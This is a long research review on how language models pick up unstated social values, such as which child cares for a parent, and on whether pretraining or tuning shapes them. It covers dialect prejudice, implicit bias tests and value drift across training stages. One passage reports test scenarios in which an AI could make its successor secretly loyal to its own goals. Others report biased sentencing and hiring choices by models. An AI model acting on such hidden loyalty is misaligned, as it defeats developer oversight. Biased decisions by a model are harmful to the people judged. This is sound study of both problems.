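Even a language model that predicted a period's books perfectly would be a model of those books, not of the period's population. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that models trained on historical texts capture the structure of surviving archives, which depend on who could write, in which genres, and what libraries kept. It distinguishes between claims about texts, claims about a period's discourse and claims about its population.

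A model could support the claim that surviving novels give a reason more often when a son nurses a parent than when a daughter does. Further evidence is needed to show that writers of the time generally thought this way, and still more to show that most people did. The collections are narrow, with Harvard's library supplying nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text and one library in Kraków supplying about four fifths of the Polish corpus. Women who nursed their fathers and never published appear mainly in what other people wrote.

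Whether the archive is representative matters less for a study of how models learn, because the model learns only from the archive. The more serious problem is that old texts state their norms openly. Sermons and conduct books told daughters what they owed their parents, so a model trained on the period's writing may have learned that norm from those statements rather than from texts that presuppose it.

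### Taking the statements out

To test whether a model can learn a norm from texts that only presuppose it, researchers could remove explicit statements of the norm from the corpus, train a new model on what remains, and check whether its output still reflects the norm. In 2025, Underwood and colleagues proposed a related experiment in which researchers would tune models with and without the works of a particular group of writers and compare the views on marriage in the models' output.

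Friedman and colleagues' program for scoring passages against a norm could find candidates. People would then apply the negation and question tests to a sample, and a second program could learn from their decisions. The filter should also remove denials and debates, since a sentence like "It is not true that daughters should nurse their fathers" contains the norm but rejects it. It should keep "Even his son came to wash him".

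Comparing the filtered model only with the original would be misleading, because removing text also changes the amount of training data and the balance of genres. The researcher needs a control corpus with the same number of passages removed, of similar length and genre but on unrelated subjects. The researcher should also remove every passage about caring for a parent from another corpus, to show how much of the preference comes from general associations between women and care.

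Let D again be the difference in differences that measures how much more readily a model treats a daughter's nursing as ordinary than a son's. The share of the effect that doesn't depend on explicit statements is

share = (D_filtered − D_no care) / (D_control − D_no care)

With invented values of 0.15 for the filtered corpus, 0.05 for the corpus without any care and 0.20 for the control, the share is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds.

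The filter will miss some statements, and scanning errors will make it miss more. In a sample of 20 passages from the Polish corpus, Kocur found nine too scrambled to correct, some with two newspaper columns interleaved line by line. If a corpus contains 50,000 statements of the norm and the filter catches 99%, 500 remain. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, 343 replies shifted models' beliefs. The 500 statements could also have an effect, though they would be scattered among billions of words, whereas the replies made up a whole fine-tuning set. The researcher should therefore train models after removing half, 90% and 99% of the statements. If D keeps falling as more are removed, the remaining statements may explain what is left of the preference. If D levels off well above its value for the corpus without any care, they probably don't.

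Training several small models this way is affordable. Kocur's largest model took 93 hours to train on one rented graphics card and cost about $67. Small models may miss faint patterns, so a negative result would need checking with a larger model. The researcher should score the base models' probabilities directly to avoid the assumptions that instruction tuning can add.

The test items must also suit the period. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in older English, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of a modern model, Qwen3, fell from 66% to 54%. The items about guilt are essential, because a filtered corpus may still show far more daughters than sons at bedsides. But for a model of 1870, the child who "rang on Sundays" would have to write instead, since homes had no telephones.

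## What released assistants take for granted in their answers

Researchers can filter a corpus or train a small period model themselves, but they usually get the assistants that people use every day already trained, without the training text. They can still *audit* an assistant, which means giving it many requests and looking for patterns in its answers. The audits most relevant to unstated values give the assistant a task it can't do without favouring some value, and they don't mention that value in the request or ask the assistant what it believes.

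### Fruit baskets, flights and a line from the Quran

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* compares six models with 100 people in the United States on 30 everyday tasks, such as choosing a flight or tidying up an email. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model did every task 100 times in August and September 2024, in a new conversation each time. At least some models differed significantly from people on all 30 tasks, and all six did on 21. At least some models differed from one another on 27 tasks.

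| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit at a farmers' market for $50, not a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%, the other five 5% or less |
| Pay $15 instead of $12.50 to a shop that doesn't sell customers' data | 70% | All six 100% |
| Take the flight with the lowest emissions, at a higher price | 28% | Llama 3.1 and Claude about 50%, the others 0% to 17% |
| Keep Pittsburgh words such as "yinz" when correcting a note's grammar | 76% | Three models 70% to 100%, Llama 3.1 6%, Claude and Gemini 0% |
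| Keep a Quran quotation when making an email more professional | 46% | Four models always or nearly always, Claude 27%, Gemini 0% |
| Suggest English as a Spanish speaker's next language | 56% | All six 0% |

A significant difference between models and people doesn't always mean they follow different norms. All six models paid extra for privacy, as most people did, and count as different only because the models did so every time. Running one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than polling 100 people. The researchers don't think matching the poll would be enough. If 60% of people would buy the greener product, they argue, an assistant should find out what its own user wants rather than buy it 60% of the time.

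The two editing jobs come closest to presupposition. The user asked for a more professional email and didn't mention religion. An assistant that deletes the scripture quotation treats scripture as unprofessional without saying so, and a user who accepts the edit may also accept that standard. The results were similar when the researchers supplied ten students' test scores and asked for two study groups. Five of the six models usually put the high scorers together, while people and GPT-4o generally mixed them.

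Other rows are harder to interpret. The models suggested Portuguese or French to the Spanish speaker instead of English, but this may not show a preference for those languages. The researchers wrote all their requests in English, so the suggestions may reflect an assumption that the speaker already knew it.

The researchers also varied some of the requests. Rephrasing them usually changed nothing. Telling the models that the restaurant was in Japan, where tipping is considered rude, lowered their tips only slightly. But reordering the options in three multiple-choice jobs substantially changed all six models' choices, though it never brought them close to the human pattern. If values are stable patterns in a model's choices, a preference that depends on which flight is listed first hardly counts as one. Most of the 30 jobs had no list of options, so this problem doesn't undermine the whole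 audit. The human participants were also spending imaginary money and could probably tell that some questions had an ethical side.

### Speeches for opposing politicians

Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, counted presuppositions in politicians' speeches and in counterparts written by ChatGPT-4. They used two speeches each by Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen in France and by Elly Schlein and Giorgia Meloni in Italy. For each counterpart, they gave ChatGPT-4 the politician's name and party, the occasion, the topic and the original speech's opening lines. They looked for presuppositions that conveyed questionable content to the speaker's advantage, and kept the 278 they could agree on.

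Most of these presuppositions came from two kinds of trigger. One was the definite description, as in Meloni's promise to smash "the Euromonster", which presupposes that such a monster exists. The other was the change-of-state verb, which here includes "build", "defend" and "reinforce" as well as "start". A call to build a fairer Europe, for example, presupposes that Europe is not yet fair enough.

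ChatGPT's speeches contained more of these presuppositions per thousand words than the politicians' did. ChatGPT relied mainly on change-of-state verbs and used presuppositions mostly to take a stand on an issue. The politicians used definite descriptions more than ChatGPT did, often to attack someone, as when Schlein spoke of "your inhuman decree". Six common change-of-state verbs appeared 17 times in the speeches ChatGPT wrote as Schlein and twice in her own, even though the sample of her own speeches was 50% longer.

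The verbs conveyed different things depending on whom ChatGPT was imitating. When imitating Le Pen, it called for a Europe that "defends its borders", which suggests that something threatens them, as does the negated version, "a Europe that does not defend its borders". As Schlein, it defended an open, multicultural Europe. The same model produced both speeches, so neither is evidence of what it would take for granted when advising a user. It had learned which presuppositions fit each politician, and it could predict those norms without adopting them.

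Patterns that stay the same whichever politician the model imitates are better evidence about the model itself. Two possible examples are how seldom ChatGPT used presuppositions to criticise and how often it used them to talk about building things. Le Pen herself called the European Union the "UE.RSS", a play on the French initials of the Soviet Union, and the researchers found no presuppositions with "build" in their sample of her speeches. When imitating her, ChatGPT used the verb that way three times, once to call for a Europe that listens to its peoples. Garassino and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make the model less confrontational may explain the lack of criticism, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training data. Eight short speeches are also a very small sample. Generating speeches on the same topics without naming a politician would help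 show which presuppositions the model supplies without an assigned point of view.

### Summaries that changed sides

In an early example, GPT-3 changed values that texts had stated openly. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues had access to the 2021 base model before its public release, and asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. Their 2026 paper, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, reports that the model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique as dating advice based on supposed differences between the sexes.

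The researchers connect these changes to the training text, more than 93% of which was in English and much of it American. GPT-3 was a base model, so it may have continued the request with what American websites usually say about guns instead of summarising the policy. The values in United Nations and UNESCO documents changed less, which the researchers think is because many countries negotiated the wording. Another possible reason is that GPT-3 was trained on a lot of text in the same official style. The study is a close reading of selected cases, so it doesn't measure how often the values changed. It does show that a model can override a value stated in the prompt, so the prompt is an unreliable guide to the values in the answer.

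### Even-handed answers and lopsided choices

Later models learned to avoid open prejudice. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests of social bias, which it passed. One test presents a text and asks questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. In 98% of the cases where the text gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 responded that the information was insufficient.

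The researchers then gave eight models an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test. The model receives two words for people, such as "girl" and "boy", and has to write one of them next to each word on a list. The score is

bias = (share of the girl's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the boy's words that fit it) − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science, mathematics or engineering. The bias score for that answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 is no bias and 1 is the maximum. In another answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

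A second test measured bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the weddings workshop. It was also more likely to recommend the candidate with a white-sounding name for an executive job and the other candidate for a secretarial one. Across the eight models, each test found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the decisions were less biased than the word lists.

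GPT-4's answers were much less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science and 100% of the time that they should study humanities. Similarly, an assistant could answer yes when asked whether a son should help his father, answer yes about a daughter too, and still pick the daughter when it has to choose one. In the earlier table of direct and indirect results, that assistant would reject the norm when asked but follow it on the rota.

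### Do word lists measure values?

"Lovely" doesn't belong with "white" any more than with "black", so the list has no correct completion. Grice's listeners look for the point of a request, and a model may similarly interpret this one as a request for stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) argues that ChatGPT interprets one of these prompts, to assign words to Sara or John, this way. The result would then show that the model knows the stereotype, as any well-read person does.

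Scores also depend on how researchers run the model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that letting models reason before they answer reduced bias of this kind by up to 91% in some settings. Reasoning might do this by overriding an association the models have, or by helping them detect that the question has no sensible answer.

Another worry is that the lists only reproduce which words occur together. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with associations in OpenAI's word embeddings, since GPT-4's own embeddings are not public. The correlation was 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 for averages over each stereotype, so word statistics seem to explain much of the pattern, but not all of it.

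The best reply is that the associations predict decisions. Each one-point increase in a prompt's bias score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7. Starting from even odds, a move from no bias to the maximum would raise the probability of such a decision from 50% to about 73%. By contrast, according to *Bias in Language Models* (2024), earlier research had largely found that measures taken from inside a model do little to predict bias in use.

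The link between the two scores may be weaker than it looks. To pair them, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, so its decision may have been influenced by the word list it had just written. They also matched the two tasks in content, which they acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles before making the decision, so it could have made Ben a manager in his profile and then chosen sensibly between the two people it had invented.

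Other studies support the general pattern but cast doubt on individual scores. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method and found no bias when it asked models directly, but mostly consistent bias in word pairings across languages. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used tests rank the same models differently, so a developer could choose the test on which its model looks best.

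*StereoTales* (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models and found 1,580 associations between characters' attributes, some of which people judged harmful. Writing a story doesn't force a model to make a choice or complete a list, so it's harder to blame these associations on a strange question. But they could still reflect predictions of what people usually do rather than norms about what people should do.

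### Counting the steps before an answer

Lee and Lai tried to get around the problem by telling the model what to answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their test of reasoning models in 2026, and the preprint, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), describes ten versions of it. In one version, the model receives the rule "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family" and then sorts a name such as Steve. A second condition reverses the rule. Both rules are equally easy to follow, so the researchers compare the number of *reasoning tokens*, the tokens the model writes before its answer.

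OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 (8B) showed the same tendency on most of the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens on the race and gender tests when the rule matched the stereotype. It often recognised the exercise, and discussed bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because on the race tests Claude discussed bias more when the rule went against the stereotype, yet still used fewer tokens.

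o3-mini and Claude also refused mostly under opposite conditions, nearly always on the race tests. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype, while about 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched it. Lee and Lai attribute the contrast to differences in how the companies tuned their models, which would mean that token counts partly reflect tuning.

*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes the token count as the amount of effort a model puts in. Effort can have several causes, even in people. Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* reports an analysis of Implicit Association Test data from more than 115,000 people. The analysis found that people respond more cautiously to unexpected pairings, which inflates their bias scores. A reasoning model told to always link men with family might similarly use extra tokens to check that it has read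 the rule correctly.

In the flower and insect version of the test, all five models used more tokens when the rule linked insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. The higher count shows that the pairing was unexpected, not that the models hold a norm about insects. Likewise, a model that merely predicts that women will do the caring should use more tokens when the rule reverses that pairing.

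### One rota, several possible histories

Suppose an assistant gives the daughter five days out of seven on a care rota for a parent, however the researcher words the request and whichever child the request mentions first. Different kinds of training could lead to this same rota. The assistant could have learned the norm from novels that never state it, or from advice columns that told daughters to help their parents. Or the base model might have divided the week evenly, and preference tuning might then have favoured replies that put one person in charge, usually the daughter.

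Published audits leave this kind of question open. Bai and colleagues hypothesize that preference tuning, which also relies on comparisons, makes GPT-4 more biased when it compares two people. Kiy, Lynott and O'Donoghue (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Language Models*, reviewed the research and found no work on whether patterns in language cause implicit bias in models. Comparing releases doesn't help much either. Llama 2's average tip was 18.0% and Llama 3.1's was 15.3%, but Meta had changed the model's size, training text and tuning between the two. A hosted model can even change during a study, as Johnson and colleagues suspected when GPT-3's answers improved noticeably between their first and second rounds of tests.

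A lopsided decision may come from what a model experiences in use rather than from its training. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which models hired members of four invented peoples and learned after each choice whether it had worked out. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, but the models still developed biases about which people suited which jobs. Because the peoples were invented, the models could not have learned these biases from training texts. An assistant that remembers past conversations could acquire a habit about daughters in the same way, from a few families in which the daughter's turn happened to go well.

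An auditor can rule out that last possibility by starting each conversation afresh, as the researchers who studied everyday tasks did. To find out whether tuning introduced the preference, researchers also need to compare the assistant with its base model, as they have done for prejudice against dialects. Even then, tracing a preference to novels or to advice columns would require control over the training text, which auditors of commercial assistants don't have.

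## Values before and after instruction tuning

Comparing an assistant with its base model requires access to both. The developers of some open models publish a copy from every stage of training, so researchers can ask each copy the same questions and see when the answers change.

### One model at five stages

In 2026, researchers did this with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers also published its training data. They tested the base model and the model after each of four further stages: instruction tuning on examples of written-out reasoning, instruction tuning on ordinary requests, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

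The test has 43,960 queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without asking about either directly. In an invented example, a user asks how two children should share their father's care, and any useful answer leans towards family duty or towards personal freedom. Claude had written 14 sample answers to each query, which ranged from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A judge model used them to place Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher position won. The researchers then gave every value a score *s* that fits the pattern of wins:

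P(value i beats value j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

This has the same form as the formula for preference tuning given earlier. A value that scores one point above another should win about 73% of the contests between them. The scores are relative, so a value can drop in the ranking just because others have risen.

Olmo's ranking of values changed most in the second round of instruction tuning and in preference tuning, and less in the round on written-out reasoning. It changed least in reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only correct answers. The base model readily went along with harmful requests. Instruction tuning, which included examples written for safety, raised values such as "trauma responsiveness", but preference tuning then lowered such values and raised others, such as "luxury" and "goal orientation".

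Refusals distort these rankings. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the sample answers that favour the value most are consistently refusals. A model that learns to refuse more often therefore ranks higher on all of these values, although refusing may be the only thing it has learned. Among 12 leading models, the rankings of Claude models rose strongly the more closely a value was tied to refusing, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 fell strongly.

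The researchers built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was willing to answer, with no refusals among the sample answers. The values associated with refusal in the first test still tended to rise and fall together, though less closely. A more general caution probably links them, much as a single internal direction accounted for most of what models learned in the experiments on risk. A norm about daughters would hardly ever cause a refusal, so this distortion shouldn't affect it. But the 265 labels are too broad to detect such a norm. "Family duty" could keep its place in the ranking even if the duty shifted from daughters alone to both sons and daughters.

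### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models for opinions more directly. At many points during tuning, they gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Instruction tuning changed the answers early in the training. When one Llama model was tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model was tuned on a set of synthetic examples called Alpaca, the neutral share hardly rose, but the supportive share rose by 15 points. The examples differed in the same way. On the test's topics, 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca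 ones were supportive. People use both collections to teach models to follow requests, not views on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed the models' values little, though one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the general stability to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in a pair usually differed in style and length but took the same side. When they wrote new pairs with opposite stances, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) raised support for immigration by 53 points.

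Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* gives similar evidence for much larger models. "SFT", or supervised fine-tuning, is another name for instruction tuning. The researchers applied only this stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas. They limit the conclusion to Gemini.

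Both findings seem to conflict with the large effect of preference tuning in Olmo. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. If a model becomes more compliant, dozens of values can change places in a ranking while its answers about immigration stay the same. The effect of tuning also depends on how the preferred answers compare with the model's own, not only with the rejected ones. When Olmo was tuned on pairs from a collection about harmlessness, it became less safe, even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Its own answers had been safer than either. Similarly, a pair that favours the brother's help over his absence could make a model less even-handed if the model would otherwise have suggested an equal split.

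### Naming a group and showing its dialect

The best-known evidence that tuning can change what a model says openly and leave its other judgements alone comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the *matched-guise* technique, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. The models read tweets in African American English (AAE) or Standardized American English (SAE). One speaker might write "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompt continues with words such as "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers compare the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". For *n* pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the association of an adjective x with AAE is

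(1/n) Σ log [P(x | AAE tweet) / P(x | SAE tweet)]

A positive result means the model links the adjective more strongly to African American English (AAE). The researchers used 2,019 translated pairs, and 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of one another. None of these prompts mentioned race. A separate test used prompts that explicitly named African Americans.

They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to study the effect of human feedback, the usual basis of preference tuning. The table lists the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group or dialect, and how favourably people rate each one, from −2 to 2.

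| Prompt | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy (−0.22) | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic (1.05) |
| Shows only the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy (−1.15) | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious (−1.03) |

The figure of −0.22 comes from the 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The rating rose by 1.27 when prompts named African Americans, while the small rise for the dialect was not statistically significant. With only nine prompts per condition, the test could have missed a modest improvement. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests that the rating for the dialect could have risen by up to about 0.55, less than half the rise for African Americans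 when named.

Dialect affected the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they associated with speakers. In imaginary trials with no other evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standardized American English (SAE). When the defendant was guilty of murder, they preferred a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback conceals racism without affecting it at a deeper level. They suggest that developers filter and tune against open racism because it is the kind developers know about, and that common feedback data contain no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects.

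That explanation fits the evidence, but GPT-3.5 is GPT-3's successor and differs from it in more than the addition of human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Aligning to What?*. They preference-tuned Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B) with several methods and datasets, and ran the dialect test before and after. The overall pattern of associations with AAE barely changed, while associations with named racial groups changed more.

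Barnhart and colleagues report that, on matched tweets, DPO raised Llama 3's scores for the personality traits by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly every trait, flattering or not, became more closely linked to AAE by a similar amount, so their order hardly changed. The changes varied more when race was named (standard deviation 0.232), but they varied almost as much on unmatched tweets (0.201), so the contrast between open and covert associations depends partly on which tweets are used. Barnhart and colleagues also note that the results with race named are noisy because there are few words for racial groups to test.

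Later models still show the prejudice, though newer tests don't always give the same results as older ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 (8B), DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated tweets in African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when both versions of a tweet were presented together. Bai and colleagues likewise found GPT-4 more biased when choosing between two people than when considering one.

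Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect a tweet was in made the bias worse. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models praised African Americans when the prompt named them. But Hofmann's prompts named a group of people without showing anything they had written, while Kondapally's named a dialect above a tweet written in it. A model could have learned to speak well of African Americans and still rate the writing harshly, whether or not the dialect is labeled.

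Tuning may also change how a model expresses a stereotype more than whether it expresses one. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three tuned models tended to repeat stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in an extremely positive tone; a test that scored only tone would have missed these stereotypes.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines something closer to a presupposed norm. Six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favored Standard English when continuing text in African American English. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this most strongly. A model that switches dialect this way treats Standard English as the proper way to write, although nobody has asked for a correction. The study tested only tuned models, so it can't show whether they learned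 this before or during instruction tuning.

### Swapping the tuning data

Following a single model can show when its answers change, but not whether another base model would have changed the same way. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's tuning data, with three random seeds for each combination. They could then check whether models ended up alike when they shared tuning data, which would suggest that the tuning determined the outcome, or when they shared a base, which would suggest that *pretraining*, the original training on ordinary text, did.

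The tests covered 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. Each score measures a bias indirectly, by comparing answers to two prompts that differ only in the part meant to cause it. Models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same tuning data did. On a scale where 0 means the two groups overlap completely and 1 means they are fully separate, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other people showed the same pattern.

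Even 0.104 is a low score, so the two groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of their training text. The experiment also tested cognitive biases, which are mistakes in reasoning rather than views of what is right.

On a test of whether a believable conclusion sways judgements about an argument's logic, both base models scored close to zero. After their usual tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most copies of each base model shifted in that model's usual direction even when tuned on the other's data. Something in the base models apparently affected the direction of the shift but did not show in their scores before tuning. A base model used as a baseline may therefore divide the rota evenly and still be the source of an assistant's preference for the daughter.

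### Changing the earlier text

In *alignment pretraining* experiments, researchers change the documents a base model learns from and then tune every version identically. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's training text was extra documents in which AI systems behave as their developers intend in high-stakes situations. Each test scenario offered two actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

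The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action, the one against its developers' intentions, 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the extra documents. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. They then tuned both models identically on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. The extra documents still made a difference after this tuning. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% and 9%.

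In one exception, a model trained on extra documents about *badly* behaved AI started out worse than the ordinary one, at 51%, but ended up better after tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for tuning to target. If so, sexism might be easier to correct in a base model trained on openly sexist texts than in one whose training texts only presupposed a daughter's duty.

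The extra documents explain why the AI acts as it does, so what they teach is largely stated. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) also used largely explicit lessons, adding written reasoning about safety late in pretraining, a stage called *mid-training*. After tuning, attacks on a Qwen3 (4B) model trained this way succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a version that had only the tuning. These experiments show that an early lesson can last through tuning, but not whether a lesson that no document spelled out would last as well.

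Other values have proved more fragile. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 invented documents about compassion for animals. They tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests and replies and another on 5,000 programming tasks. On 30 English questions, the first copy's score for concern about animals fell from 60.2% to 35.7%. The second copy scored 65.2%, not significantly different from the starting score. The gap between the two copies also appeared in other languages, although all the tuning was in English.

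The tuning examples almost certainly contained no arguments against animals, so a value can weaken without anyone contradicting it. Brazilek and Dunn connect this with the erosion they saw in their own animal welfare experiment. But along with its compassion score, the first copy's score on control questions fell by 33 points, and its score for general moral reasoning fell from 58.0% to 46.4%. It may have learned to give plainer answers that mention fewer considerations, which would lower its scores regardless of its values.

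The amount of added text could explain why compassion faded in the study by Seawell and colleagues while good behaviour lasted in the one by Tice and colleagues. Tice and colleagues spread billions of tokens over the whole of training, while Seawell and colleagues added 3,000 documents near the end. The tests also differed. Tice and colleagues had the model choose between two actions, which doesn't depend on its writing style, while Seawell and colleagues used a judge to score free answers, which could credit only what the model mentioned. A norm that runs through a century of novels is closer to the Tice study in the amount of text, but closer to the Seawell study in how it would be tested, since nobody would test for it with a choice between two actions.

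### What the tuning examples take for granted

Tuning data carry values that nobody set out to teach, as the neutral answers in WildChat show. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) looked for such values in four popular collections of ranked answers. The researchers used a language model to list the values each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, they then selected the pairs of answers in which only one expressed it, and trained models to prefer that answer.

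Before this selection, the collections gave only weak guidance on values. When only one answer in a pair expressed honesty, it was preferred 45% of the time. For creativity, the figure was 51%. This supports Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary preference tuning leaves opinions unchanged.

Human readers found empathy, the most common value, in only 38% of the answers that the program had labelled with it, compared with 94% for legality. Arora and colleagues think that people expect empathy from every assistant and so notice it only when it is unusually strong. The program may also have mislabelled some answers. But if Arora and colleagues are right, annotators reviewing tuning data could miss a norm they share because they take it for granted, which is also why a novelist would leave it unstated.

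Training a model to express one value also changed how often it expressed others. The researchers had eight models write about political issues and counted the values expressed in the texts. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. Instruction-tuned models trained for deception did nearly the opposite, most often expressing transparency, accountability and understanding. The models were also prompted to express the target value in these tests, so training alone may not have caused all of the changes in other values. Without that prompt, training instruction-tuned models raised the share of texts expressing the target value only from about 3% to about 4%.

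Training for a value also had side effects on behaviour. Models trained for empathy or honesty refused more harmful requests, while those trained for creativity refused fewer than models trained for violence. Training for any of the 15 values made the models more validating towards users. A developer who trains an assistant to be warmer might therefore make it less likely to ask a user why only the sister is on the rota.

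Preference tuning can reward Standard English even if no guideline says it is better, because reward models can add a standard of their own. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of how models respond to dialect and to stated identity, reports earlier research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering examples with an undesirable trait out of the tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. If filters miss traits that an automatic judge can recognise in a single answer, they are unlikely to catch a norm that is visible only across many answers.

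### Direct questions, indirect tests

Much of the disagreement about how much tuning matters corresponds to the kind of question researchers asked. Bhatia and colleagues asked models for opinions and found that the tuning data largely determined the answers. Itzhak and colleagues compared models' choices in matched scenarios and found that the base model mattered more than the tuning data. Hofmann and colleagues found both patterns in one comparison, with a large change when the prompt named African Americans and no clear change when it showed only their dialect. This is roughly what one would expect, because tuning examples contain many open questions about controversial subjects and few situations built to reveal an unstated preference.

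But the kind of question can't fully explain these results. The Olmo queries were indirect, yet tuning still rearranged the model's values. Tice and colleagues used scenarios that describe the ethical choice openly, yet the early documents kept their effect. The content of the tuning data seems to matter more in both cases. Olmo's tuning data included examples about safety, the value that moved most in its rankings. The tuning data in Tice and colleagues' study dealt mainly with users who want help to cause harm, whereas the test scenarios involved AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers.

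On either explanation, a norm that daughters should care for elderly parents could well survive tuning. Probably few example conversations are about who nurses an old man, and even fewer would treat a son and a daughter differently in a way that a reviewer noticed. Tuning could still affect the norm through its general effects, as it seems to have affected compassion for animals. Researchers could check this directly by giving the model from each of Olmo's published training stages the same care rota and asking whose duty the care is.

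## Whether tuning removes an unstated value or suppresses its expression

Suppose researchers gave Olmo that rota, and the base model assigned the daughter five of the seven days while the tuned assistant split the week evenly. Tuning could have produced the even split in four ways.

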